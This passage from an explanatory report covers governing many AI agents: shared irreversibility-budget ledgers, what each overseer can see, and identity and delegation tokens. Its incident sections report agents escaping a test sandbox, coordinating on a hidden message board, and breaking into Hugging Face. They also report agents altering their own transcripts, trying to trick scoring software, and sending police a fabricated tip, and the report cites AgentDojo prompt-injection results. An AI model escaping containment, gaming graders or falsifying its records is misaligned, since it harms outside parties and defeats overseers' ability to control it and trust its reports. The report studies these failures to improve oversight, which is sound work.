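Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's solution is a shared ledger, kept outside the agents, that counts every agent's actions toward a running total of commitments. They call the limit on this total an "irreversibility budget", a term that had already appeared in *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026), a proposal for military AI agents. In Sahoo's proposal, each action receives a score from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (irreversible), and an agent whose total reaches a limit has to stop until a human authorises it to continue. The newer proposal covers many agents at once and does not leave the accounting to them.

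If one of the fifty agents wants to place a $15,000 order, the ledger handles it as follows:

1. **Price the action.** The ledger's software works out what type of action this is and how much the company might lose. It doesn't rely on the agent's own description, and it charges the highest matching price for anything it can't identify. In the simulation the charge is 52 cents per dollar, an amount that covers the loss on 95% of orders. This order therefore costs $7,800 of the budget.
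2. **Check every level.** The agent, the workflow it belongs to and the company each have an account. For each account, the software checks that commitments so far + outstanding reservations + the new charge ≤ the budget. If any account would go over, the software refuses the order or refers it to someone with authority to make an exception.
3. **Reserve the amount.** If every account has room, the software reserves $7,800 in each of them. It does the checking and reserving as a single operation. Otherwise two agents could both see that $8,000 was left and both spend it.
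4. **Confirm or cancel.** If the order goes through, the reservation becomes a commitment. If it falls through, the software releases the $7,800 for other orders.

At $7,800 each, 32 equal orders use $249,600, which fills the budget. Their expected loss is 32 × $3,750 = $120,000, or 48% of the limit. The difference is a safety margin, because the company will recover less than usual on some orders.

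*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026), which describes an earlier ledger for agents, accepts the same drawback. Its ledger deducts the cautious estimate and doesn't immediately return the difference if the actual loss is smaller, so it can start blocking actions well before the company has lost close to the full amount.

The last step is harder when the other party doesn't reply. Eberhardt and Habiba describe a hypothetical airline that needs 300 hotel rooms after a disruption and has 200,000 dirhams to spend. It reserves 72,000 for the first hotel and 58,000 for the second, which leaves 70,000, enough for a third booking at 52,000. If the deadline passes without a confirmation from the first hotel, the hotel may have ignored the booking, or it may have accepted and its message is late. If the airline releases the 72,000 and spends it elsewhere, it could end up owing money for both bookings.

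Under the proposed rule, the airline keeps the money reserved until the hotel either confirms the deal or formally closes it. This ties up money during a communications failure, but it ensures that the airline can pay for every confirmed room. Tests of the rules in a small formal model found no violations. Without the budget check, the airline could overcommit, and if it was allowed to release money at the deadline, a confirmed booking could lose its funding. The booking system itself has not been built.

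The airline sets aside the most it could owe, which is more cautious than charging 52 cents per dollar. If the purchasing company did the same, its $250,000 budget would have room for only 16 orders of $15,000.

### What the ledger prevented and what it blocked

With the shared ledger, the simulated company stayed within its limit in all 300 runs. Exposure averaged about 48% of the limit, regardless of the number of agents. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler estimate that the true chance of exceeding the limit is at most 1.3%, but this bound applies only within the simulation, where they set both the losses and the charges.

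The ledger approved all the routine orders before the burst but only 14% of the burst orders, or about 17 of the 125 in the rough calculation. The burst also used up the budget, so routine orders placed later in the day had to wait until it was renewed. The simulation counts the refused orders but not what the refusals cost. If the price really was about to rise, many of those orders would have saved the company money. The basic ledger also approves orders first come, first served, so it could approve 17 unimportant purchases and refuse an essential one.

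Raising the budget lets more orders through but weakens the protection. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler doubled the budget to $500,000, the company exceeded its $250,000 limit in up to 33% of runs. When they instead halved the budget to $125,000, 93% of routine orders still went through.

A better option may be to let someone approve a limited number of exceptions. With up to 50 exceptions, 93% of orders after the burst could go ahead, adding $75,000 in exposure. The study doesn't count approved exposure as exceeding the limit, so the exceptions make the company's total risk larger than the headline results imply. The approver also needs time to consider each exception properly.

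An exception shouldn't raise the agent's ordinary limit. *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposal for controlling payments by agents, gives an example in which two people approve a $50,000 payment that exceeds what the agent may spend by itself. Their approval covers only that payment, and the same limits apply to the next one. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler likewise record exceptions in a separate account.

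One badly behaved group of agents can also use up the budget that others need. In one test, this left an innocent group able to complete only 48% of its work. Giving the groups separate limits within the company's budget raised that to 89%. (Passing part of a budget on to sub-agents raises further problems.)

### Alternatives to a shared ledger

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tested a circuit breaker, which stops all the agents once the company's measured losses reach the limit. When losses were measured instantly, average exposure was 1.03 times the limit. With a delay of 50 ticks, it was 2.2 times the limit, almost as bad as having no shared control. A circuit breaker acts only after the agents have committed, so it is a useful backup but a poor substitute for checking orders in advance.

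A simpler cap would add up the full price of every order. This is easy to understand, but it treats an order the company can cancel for a refund the same as a final one. On a mixture of the two, the ledger allowed 1.8 times as much spending as this cap, and 1.7 times as much as the best cap that counted every order at the same rate. The advantage fell to 1.2 times when the types of order were more alike. A company whose orders all carry similar risks might reasonably prefer the simple cap.

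Another option is to divide the budget equally in advance, giving each of the fifty agents $5,000. At 52 cents per dollar ordered, that covers an order of about $9,600. The typical order is $15,000, so most agents couldn't make an ordinary purchase even when few others were buying. A shared budget avoids this because the agents that are buying can use what the others don't.

The ledger also did better than per-order checks when agents split a large sum into many small orders. The researchers simulated colluding agents that tried to move $1.5 million this way. Per-order checks let all of it through, and the company's exposure reached 3.9 times its limit. The ledger let through $459,000, however finely the agents split the money, because its charges depend on the amount at risk rather than the number of orders. Capping each agent at 5% of the budget reduced this to $200,000.

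That would still be a serious theft. The ledger can't distinguish fraudulent orders from real ones, and attackers can wait for the budget to renew. When attackers spread their orders over three budget periods, 72% went through.

### When the charges are wrong

The ledger's results so far assume that it charges the right amount for each order. The next table shows what happened in the simulation when it didn't.

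| What went wrong | Result |
|---|---|
| Charges were half what they should have been | Over the limit in 32% of runs |
| Charges were four times what they should have been | Only 5% of proposed spending went through |
| Colluding agents passed off final payments as refundable | Over the limit in 77% of runs |
| The alert that caused the burst also cut recovery from 75% to 25% | Over the limit in 59% of runs |
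| The same, but the ledger raised its charges after 5 ticks | Over the limit in 39% of runs |

Charging too little is worse than charging too much because the company may not notice. At half the correct rate, the charge is 26 cents per dollar, barely more than the average loss of 25 cents. That leaves almost no safety margin, but the ledger still shows everything within budget. If the charges are too high, people will notice the system refusing their orders and can correct the rate. A company that isn't sure what to charge should therefore start high.

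Mislabelled payments are dangerous because they bypass the pricing. The design is meant to prevent this by identifying each action from evidence such as the tool the agent called and the receipt that came back. Someone has to write and maintain the rules for identifying actions, and the test shows that the design depends heavily on them.

The shared alert is harder to handle because the ledger charges for each order as though its losses were independent of the others'. The event that makes all the agents buy may also make it harder to recover the money from any of their orders. For example, if fifty agents rush to buy the same material and its price then collapses, the company can't easily resell any of it.

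When recovery falls to 25%, an order charged at $7,800 loses $11,250 on average. On the earlier round figures, the ledger might hold about 17 burst orders and 15 routine ones. Together they would lose roughly $250,000, which is the limit. This is consistent with the company exceeding the limit in a little over half the runs.

Raising the charges during the burst helps only if it happens almost immediately. The remaining budget has room for 17 burst orders, and the agents propose about 2.5 orders per tick, so they would fill it in about seven ticks. This probably explains why a five-tick delay still left the company over its limit in 39% of runs, and why a ten-tick delay was no better than doing nothing.

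Mohammadi and Bindschaedler consider this the main unsolved problem. They suggest having companies declare in advance which workflows are likely to lose money together and charging more for each additional order from such a group. They haven't shown that anyone can set these charges accurately.

The ledger is also largely untested in practice. A reservation and confirmation took about 2.6 microseconds, but this was in memory on one machine, without protection against crashes. A real ledger would have to save every change and, if it ran on several machines, keep them in agreement. The simulation didn't include refunds, which would free up budget and might make the ledger less restrictive than it appears.

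### Evidence from recorded agents

To check whether real agents act together in this way, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public tests of AI agents. They found that 22% of the agents' tool calls were actions with effects outside the agent, such as paying, refunding, deleting or sending something.

The first test, τ-bench, gives agents customer-service tasks. The researchers took 165 tasks that agents had attempted at least three times and treated each task's attempts as a group of agents facing the same situation. The agents agreed on which outside actions to take far more often than chance would predict, and the task determined their actions more than the individual agent did.

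The second test, AgentDojo, plants malicious instructions in material that agents read while doing other work. The researchers examined 35 such instructions, each encountered in at least 20 runs. On average, 84% of the agents that encountered the same instruction took the same outside action, even though they were working on different tasks. The lowest figure for any instruction was 48%.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler conclude that agents' actions are usually correlated. Their evidence is stronger than the simulation because it comes from AI models, but it supports a narrower claim. Tasks in tests like τ-bench usually have a correct answer, so competent agents ought to agree. The AgentDojo result is more worrying because it suggests that one piece of malicious text could lead many agents to make the same bad commitment. Neither test measures how often agents in real companies encounter the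 same trigger at the same time, or how much money the companies could recover afterwards.

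## What each overseer can see

Suppose an employee asks the purchasing agent for forty office chairs. To do this job, the agent uses all four systems it has access to. Several people and companies each handle part of the job and may keep their own records, but most of those records cover only a fragment of it.

An agent's operator generally has access to all of its outputs, while the provider of a tool or service knows only about the outputs that involve its own service (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, *Visibility into AI Agents*, 2024). The payments company, for example, receives a request to pay for the chairs but never sees the email that led to it.

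The table applies this to each party in the chair order. One of them is the identity provider, the login system that checks who is asking for access and issues tokens.

| Party | What it can see | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Employee who asked | The request and the agent's final message | The steps in between, unless the software displays them |
| Company that runs the agent | Everything that goes into and comes out of the agent, if the company keeps the records | What outside services do once they have the agent's request |
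| Model provider | The text that the company sends to the model, and the actions that the model requests | Whether those actions really happened, beyond what the company's software reports back |
| Identity provider | Which account received a token, when, and for what scope | What the agent did with the token, and any use of the payments key |
| Mail service | The messages that the agent read and sent | The order and the payment |
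| Supplier portal | The agent's searches and its order | The competing quotes that arrived by email |
| Payments system | The payee, the amount and the key | Which copy of the agent paid, and who added the supplier to the records |
| Document drive | Which files the service account changed | The payments that relied on those files |
| Supplier | The emails, the order and the money | Whether a person or an agent wrote to it, and what the company had authorised |

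The company can see the most, but only if it runs the agent's software itself and keeps the records. It may prefer not to keep them, because the text an agent works from can contain personal or confidential information. Chan and colleagues report that in 2024 some cloud providers already offered business customers the option of having no logs kept of a model's inputs and outputs, or having them kept only briefly (72 hours, in Google's case). A company with such an arrangement can't ask its model provider months later what the agent read.

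A company that rents a finished agent from a vendor sees less. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga points out that the vendor has the record of the agent's steps, while the company has the logs of the accounts the agent used. Chan and colleagues add that a user may be able to build an agent out of systems from several operators, in which case perhaps no operator sees all of its outputs.

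For oversight, it is enough that someone can combine the relevant records when they need to. Showing everything to everyone would be a bad solution, because the supplier shouldn't see the company's budget, and Chan and colleagues warn that once agents do much of a person's work, information about the agents may amount to information about the person.

### Losing the actor, the sequence or the reason

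An overseer with a partial view may be unable to tell who acted, what the action was part of, or why it happened. These gaps have different causes, so fixing one may not help with the others.

Shared credentials make it hard to tell who acted. If one copy of the purchasing agent pays the wrong account at 10:04, the payments log contains the time, the amount and the key that all the copies share. The company could check which copies were running at that moment. If there were twelve, that would narrow the search from fifty sets of records to twelve, but it wouldn't identify the copy that made the payment. If the agent uses an employee's login instead, the log wrongly attributes the payment to that employee.

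When an agent works across separate services, no single service's log shows the full sequence of its actions. If the purchasing agent invents a supplier and pays it, the drive's log shows that a service account added a supplier record at 9:00, and the payments log shows that someone with the key paid a listed supplier at 9:20. Both entries look routine. Even someone who compared the logs might not notice that the same agent took both actions, because it appears under a different credential in each.

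People who approve actions in advance can have the same difficulty. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, describe an approval screen that asks a person to agree to "Schedule follow-up emails". That label covers five tools, one of which queries a customer database with 50,000 records. If the first agent's work triggers a second agent, the approver can look up each agent's tools separately, but no screen shows the combined sequence. Nguyen and colleagues generated their list of threats with an AI model and had an expert check it, so this is a plausible hazard, not an observed failure.

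Overseers can't tell why an agent acted as it did without the text it was working from, which the software may delete when the task ends. Suppose the agent paid twice the usual price for the chairs. It may have found every cheaper model out of stock, misread a currency, or followed an instruction that somebody had planted in a quote. The company should respond differently to each, but the order and the payment look the same in all three cases.

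Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, similarly distinguishes a log of what happened from evidence of why someone authorised it. Asking the agent to write down its reasons only partly fixes this, as the PocketOS agent's "confession" showed. Solozobov would rely on a stated reason only if something outside the model backs it up, such as a check run by the payment software.

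### When the evidence exists in pieces

Solozobov uses the term "evidence fragmentation" for when the records of one decision are spread across the agents' contexts, their tool logs and the messages between them. The records are in different formats, some disappear when the task ends, and no shared identifier links them.

An ordinary automated system usually avoids the last of these problems. In one of Solozobov's examples, a bank's model gives a transaction a fraud score of 0.72. A separate rule refers transactions to a reviewer at 0.75, so this one goes through. The model and the rule may have separate logs, but an investigator can match the entries because both refer to the same transaction. The order for forty chairs has no shared identifier unless the company arranges one, because the mail service, the portal, the payments system and the drive each label their part in their own way.

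Solozobov counts how many of six types of evidence each of four kinds of system produces without extra equipment. Systems that follow fixed rules produce five, systems that combine rules with machine learning produce three, machine learning with a human reviewer produces one, and systems of agents produce none. Even with half credit for evidence that extra logging could recover, systems of agents score 17%, while fixed-rule systems score 92%.

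These scores are one researcher's judgements, and nobody has tested them on working systems. They apply only to systems in which a lead agent divides a goal among sub-agents. A single purchasing agent with good logs would probably score better.

Fragmentation makes it hard to reconstruct a job afterwards. The equivalent problem while the agents are still working is distributed multi-agent state, where each agent holds only part of the job's current state. For example, one instance of the purchasing agent might add a supplier's bank details and note in its own context that it hasn't verified them. A second instance finds the details in the company's records and assumes that someone has checked them. An overseer who read the second instance's entire context would find nothing wrong with the payment, because the warning is in the first instance's context, which may no longer exist.

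Some mistakes also leave no evidence. Solozobov notes that when a fraud system wrongly blocks a payment, the customer may complain and a reviewer may open a file. When it wrongly lets one through, the record looks the same as that of a legitimate payment. Likewise, the purchasing agent's overseers will hear from suppliers it fails to pay sooner than they find out about those it shouldn't have paid.

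Who can collect the logs depends on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations run under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A single organisation can order all its teams to hand over their logs, but an investigator in an open environment may not know which other organisation to ask. The most serious incident of 2026 began in a system governed by one organisation and ended in an open environment.

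### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using agents to test how well its models could hack. It had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but the agents found ways to communicate and get online, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets in Hugging Face's production systems, and downloaded four private code repositories.

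OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, contains enough dates to show who learned what, and when.

| Date in 2026 | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board, and saw forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders linked the activity to a hacking test and to the message board. On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
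| 5 July | Agents' activity had put a shared internal service out of action. Responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it, took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the incident affected OpenAI's data |
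| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems. Nobody yet connected this with Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The two companies compared what they had found, and OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible |

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role publicly the next day.

Hugging Face had evidence of the break-in and OpenAI had records of the agents that did it, but nobody had connected the two. On 17 July the companies were already in contact about the incident, though OpenAI was asking as a possible victim.

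The match came three days later, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. OpenAI told Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials, a detail Willison highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). Hugging Face had also found the name of one of OpenAI's servers and the same account at the outside service. The companies could match their records because a few identifiers happened to appear in both. With fewer in common, the match might have taken much longer.

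Hugging Face's own logs may not have helped much to identify the attacker. Some of the credentials belonged to ordinary Hugging Face users who had exposed them by accident, so the login records would have pointed to those users. OpenAI had a similar weakness internally, because many of its agents used one shared credential for the service they turned into a message board. It isn't clear how much this slowed either investigation.

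OpenAI controlled all the agents and could have collected every record, and some employees did connect the important facts. On 27 June, responders knew that agents in a hacking test were exchanging messages and probing the network, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. That decision reflected poor judgement more than a lack of information. The mistake is easier to criticise now than it would have been to avoid, since people who run hacking tests expect some suspicious activity.

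OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about the message board, or how much the communication between agents mattered, when they dealt with the damage on 5 and 6 July. Other people in the company had known about the board for more than a week, and one team had seen it in May. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had built a new board.

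Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

The alert of 19 July is also less reassuring than it looks, because it was about agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI describes those attacks as separate from the events that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. It therefore discovered its part in the Hugging Face attack while investigating something else, seven days after that attack had ended.

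We should be cautious about this timeline because it rests on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI set the scope of the outside investigation, which covered mainly 7 to 13 July and excluded the earlier events in training and OpenAI's handling of the incident. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on site at OpenAI and didn't see the company's report before publication. They can tell us a lot about what the agents did, but they didn't check who at OpenAI knew about it.

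### What the agents' own records could explain

Losing the reason was less of a problem in this case because OpenAI had kept records of the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues worked from about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and the text it produced while deciding on them. The two investigations still reached different conclusions about the motive. OpenAI says the agents were looking for the solutions to their test problems. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring software worked so that they could trick it into accepting a false result.

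Both could be true of different agents, or at different times. Even so, this is a reason not to expect too much from stored reasoning. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and some of the agents' communication was missing from the data.

The transcripts weren't entirely accurate either. In about 7% of those that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent had made the record differ from what it actually did, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, so the two reports may be about different records. Either way, an overseer shouldn't rely only on a record that the agent can influence.

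The attack also shows distributed state on a large scale. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Other agents split up its assignments and passed them on. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Someone reading one of those nine transcripts would see an agent carrying out another agent's request, but might have to read several more transcripts to find out what the request was for.

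At the time, OpenAI wasn't routinely looking for this, because its systems for monitoring models' reasoning had concentrated on employees' use of coding agents rather than on research tests. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may well be right, but OpenAI improved its detection with this incident in mind, so the claim is weak evidence of how well the system would catch something unfamiliar. An alert also helps only if it changes what people do, and the one on 27 June didn't.

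### The Medicare portal and the Philadelphia police

Two other incidents took far longer to discover. The evidence for these delays is weaker because it comes from the TechRadar article, which repeats the laboratories' statements second-hand and whose author's company sells security services.

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal that the government agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI notified the Australian government 84 days later, on 10 September.

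The relevant facts were probably recorded in two places from the start. OpenAI's record of the run would have included the agent's requests to the portal, and the portal's own logs should have included the same requests. But an agent's visit doesn't necessarily look different from a person's, and Services Australia had no particular reason to contact OpenAI. Only OpenAI was in a good position to connect the requests to its agent. After the Hugging Face attack, it searched the records of millions of past runs for misconduct, which may be how it found this one.

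The 84 days include both the time OpenAI took to discover the access and the time it took to confirm it and tell the government. The total doesn't show how long each part took, and the two delays call for different remedies. If discovery took most of the time, the problem was that nobody was reading the records, but if OpenAI knew in July and waited, better monitoring wouldn't have helped.

In the second incident, a model made by Anthropic sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. The AI Incident Database lists the case as a fabricated homicide tip. According to TechRadar, Anthropic said the tip went undetected for 72 days, which would be until 28 September.

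Here too, each side probably had only part of the information. The police had the tip but couldn't tell from the text alone that an AI agent had made it up. Investigating the tip might have shown them it was false, but wouldn't have led them to Anthropic. Anthropic presumably had an ordinary-looking record of the agent sending the message, but a false tip doesn't crash a server or trigger a security alert, so nothing prompted anyone to look.

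This case also shows the limits of the rule that an agent's operator can see everything. Anthropic could have read the message on the day the agent sent it, but when a company runs a very large number of agents, having access to their outputs doesn't mean it knows what is in them.

TechRadar mentions another Anthropic case, in which the company's test machines had live internet access because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner. The models' instructions described the test as an offline simulation. Unlike the other incidents, this one could have been caught before the agents did anything, by comparing the instructions with the network settings, but apparently nobody compared them. A model that had read those instructions might also have recorded a sensible reason for attacking a real company, namely that it thought the company was simulated.

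By TechRadar's count, four AI laboratories disclosed roughly 30 unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026, and about half affected an outside party. This count includes only incidents that the laboratories found and chose to publish. The article's author thinks the true number is over 80, based on a personal tally. We can't tell from either number how often agents misbehave, because we don't know how many incidents went unnoticed or how many agents were running.

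### How delay turns scattered evidence into missing evidence

Facts that nobody has connected can still be useful later if the records survive. According to TechRadar's article, organisations typically keep such logs for 90 days. With that retention period, the Philadelphia police would have had 18 days after the discovery to find and save their records of the tip, and Services Australia would have had six days to save its records of the first access. Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, and by then a 90-day log of the break-ins would have been gone for about a month.

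The laboratory can see what its agent requested, and the affected organisation can see what the request did. The affected organisation often has the only independent record of the damage. If it deletes its logs before the notice arrives, nobody can check the laboratory's version. We don't know how long these particular organisations keep their logs.

Official guidance may not solve this soon. In October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published advice for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It lists four places to monitor: the model, the software around it, the machine it runs on and the network. TechRadar's article objects that the list leaves out the accounts, permissions and tokens through which an agent acts on other people's systems. The writer has a commercial interest in making this objection, but it is reasonable. Records of logins and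 tokens are among the few that the agent doesn't write itself, and on 20 July a set of credentials helped OpenAI and Hugging Face work out that they were investigating the same attack.

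## Giving each agent an identity and a traceable grant

Records of logins and tokens help an investigator only if they contain the right name. A service normally logs the name on the credential it receives, so a payment that the purchasing agent makes with the finance manager's login appears as the manager's own.

This could get an innocent manager blamed for the agent's mistake, or let a dishonest manager blame the agent for a payment the manager made. The company has lost non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that whoever took an action can't credibly deny it. NIST warns that agents working under a user's account undermine non-repudiation, which matters most in areas such as finance and health.

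NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and tying them to the person or system that operates it. Without that tie, a log would show which agent made a payment but not who was responsible for the agent.

Online shops and other consumer services have a harder problem because they have little control over how a customer's agent identifies itself. John Fiske, who chairs an identity risk group at the Kantara Initiative, an industry body, considers agents passing as humans one of the biggest risks, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*.

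### Impersonation and delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes two ways a program can use someone else's rights, called impersonation and delegation. Under impersonation, the program gets a token that identifies only the user, so the service can't distinguish the program from the user. Under delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and the service can identify both the user and the program acting for them.

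An impersonation token can have a narrow scope, expire quickly or work only once, but it still hides who acted.

The difference is easy to see in a JSON Web Token, a common format in which the authorization server writes a set of labelled facts and usually signs them so that nobody can alter them unnoticed. This simplified token lets the purchasing agent impersonate the finance manager:

```
{
  "aud": "payments-system",
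  "sub": "finance-manager",
  "scope": "pay-invoices"
}
```

This one lets the agent make the same payment under delegation:

```
{
  "aud": "payments-system",
  "sub": "finance-manager",
  "scope": "pay-invoices",
  "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent" }
}
```

The `aud` (audience) field identifies the service that should accept the token, `sub` (subject) identifies the person whose rights the token carries, and `act` (actor) identifies whoever is using those rights. Real tokens normally also include the issuer and an expiry time.

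The agent obtains such a token through token exchange, in which it sends the authorization server a subject token representing the user and an actor token representing the agent. If it sends only the subject token, the result is impersonation rather than delegation. Even if it sends both, the server's policy determines whether the new token includes both names. A company could therefore adopt token exchange and still have logs that show only the user.

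The user's own token can also contain a `may_act` field, which specifies who may act for that user. The authorization server can then refuse the exchange if another agent attempts it.

### Following one payment

Suppose the finance manager asks the purchasing agent to pay the invoice for forty office chairs. The agent passes the job to a sub-agent that specialises in payments, and the sub-agent calls the payments system. This sequence of grants is a delegation chain. With token exchange at every step, it might work like this:

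1. **The manager authorises the agent.** The manager logs in, and the authorization server issues a token with the manager in `sub` and the purchasing agent in `may_act`.
2. **The agent calls the sub-agent.** The agent exchanges the manager's token and its own for a new one, with the manager in `sub` and the purchasing agent in `act`. The sub-agent can verify that the server let the purchasing agent act for the manager.
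3. **The sub-agent prepares to call the payments system.** It exchanges the token it received, along with its own, for a third one. The server puts the sub-agent in `act` and nests the purchasing agent inside:

```
{
  "aud": "payments-system",
  "sub": "finance-manager",
  "scope": "pay-invoices",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payments-sub-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent" }
  }
}
```

4. **The payments system checks the token.** It verifies the server's signature, the audience, the expiry time and the scope, and that the sub-agent may act for the manager. It then makes the payment and can record all three names.

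(Each exchange can also narrow the scope.)

Jones and colleagues require a service to base its access decision only on the current actor and the token's main fields. Earlier actors are listed in the chain only for information. If the company discovers that a forged invoice has misled the purchasing agent, the payments system isn't supposed to refuse a payment because that agent appears further back in the chain. The authorization server would have to refuse the exchange in step 3 instead.

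In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) propose a system that considers the whole chain of delegation. It stores delegations as links between users and agents and checks them at every request, so an authorization can depend on the time or the network the agent is using. They support the design with formal proofs and speed tests on synthetic data, but it would need testing in a real company.

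The payments system also has to trust the authorization server's account of the chain. The standard allows nested actors but has no common rules for preserving, extending or validating a chain over several exchanges, as Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. They propose six ways to do this, which differ partly in how much of the chain the recipient sees. Their document is still a draft.

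The `act` field shows who was supposed to use a token, but if the token was stolen, that may not be who used it. NIST points to a protocol called DPoP (Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession), which makes the sender prove that it holds a secret key linked to the token. Token exchange also needs a check, because if the authorization server doesn't verify which program is requesting the exchange, anyone with a stolen token may be able to exchange it for others.

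The chain of authorization often breaks at the last step, when a tool's server logs in to the service behind it. South reports that MCP, the standard for connecting models to tools, didn't yet fully specify how this login should work, so developers often built their own solutions. The purchasing company has a similar problem because the agent pays with an API key that carries no names.

One solution is to put a gateway in front of the payments system. The gateway checks the token, records the manager and both agents, and then uses the API key to make the payment. The payments system's log would still show only the key, so an investigator would need the gateway's records. Those records would be complete only if no agent could get the key and bypass the gateway.

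### Whose rights is the agent using?

The payment above was a simple case because the person who asked for it was also authorized to make it. More often, an employee with no authority to make payments would ask the agent for chairs.

If the token lists the employee in `sub`, the payments system should refuse it. If it lists the finance manager, the log will make it look as if the manager authorised a purchase they had never heard of. The agent could instead act in its own name, which Jones and colleagues treat as neither impersonation nor delegation, but then the token would no longer show who wanted the chairs. This option is probably the most accurate, since the company gave the right to pay to the agent itself, but the company would need to record the employee's request separately.

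Experts disagree about whether agents should ever act in their own name. Ibrahim and Li would let an agent work only under a user's delegation, while South expects some agents to alternate between acting for a user and acting independently, with their own permissions and records. Requiring a delegation keeps a person's name in the record. But if a manager clicks "allow" once and the agent orders office supplies every night for a year, the name is weak evidence that the manager approved any particular order.

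### What should an identifier identify?

An agent's identifier could refer to the model, the deployed agent (for example, the purchasing agent as the company configured it), the instance or the task. Booth and colleagues also ask what metadata is essential. According to South, an agent's identity in late 2025 was often just a client ID, which labels the software that connects to a service and gives little information about the agent.

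The choice matters most when many copies run at once. For example, a company might run fifty instances of its purchasing agent, each paying eight invoices in a day as separate tasks, for a total of 400 payments. Its travel agent runs on the same model and makes another 100. One payment goes to the wrong account, and an investigator wants to find out what the agent had read beforehand. The table shows how many tasks the investigator might have to search if the payments log contained only one kind of identifier.

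| Identifier | Tasks to search | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 500 | Which of the company's agents paid |
| Deployed agent | 400 | Which of the fifty copies paid |
| Instance | 8 | Which invoice the copy was working on |
| Task | 1 | Whether the same copy also made mistakes on other invoices |

A task identifier seems best here, but it would be a poor choice if the cause were a new model version that misreads bank details. The investigator would then want to find every payment that involved that version, and 400 unrelated task numbers wouldn't identify them. A task identifier also wouldn't show which instance did what if several worked on the same invoice.

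A company should record an agent's identity at more than one level. South thinks the most likely near-term approach is to treat the agent like any other service but add its model, provider and version to its identity token. The company could also include the instance and task.

Recording the model would also help with "identity drift", in which an agent's capabilities change but its authorisation stays the same. Biometric Update lists this among the risks Kantara identified. For example, the company might replace the purchasing agent's model with a much more capable one. If the identifier referred only to the deployed agent, the logs would look the same before and after the change, and nothing would prompt anyone to review the agent's permissions.

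An instance number is reliable only if the instance can't choose it. If all fifty instances share a key and each writes its own number in its requests, a faulty or compromised instance could use another's number. The software that starts the instances could prevent this by giving each its own credential. South suggests SPIFFE, an existing standard that would replace shared keys with short-lived identities that running programs can prove cryptographically.

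Separate identities also create work. The purchasing company would have to issue and retire fifty a day if each instance had its own, or 400 if each task did. Software can do this automatically, but Kantara warns that identities may remain after their agents are gone, and attackers can exploit unused credentials.

### Where existing standards stop

South's October 2025 white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, concludes that existing standards work well for a single agent that uses several tools within one organisation. Its example is an employee who asks an assistant to query the customer database, update a project-management tool and search an internal knowledge base. One login system can verify the identity of both the employee and the assistant, and the company's administrators can set the rules for all three tools.

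The purchasing agent's work on the document drive fits this description, but its orders go to other companies. The supplier may also use an agent, which arranges delivery through a shipping company's agent. To confirm that the buyer authorised the delivery, the shipping company then has to verify a chain of authorisations that began two companies away.

SPIFFE won't solve this by itself, because it depends on knowing and controlling the machines a program runs on, and the shipping company can't inspect the buyer's machines. The shipping company would need a reason to trust the buyer's and supplier's authorization servers, and all three companies would have to agree on how to describe the chain.

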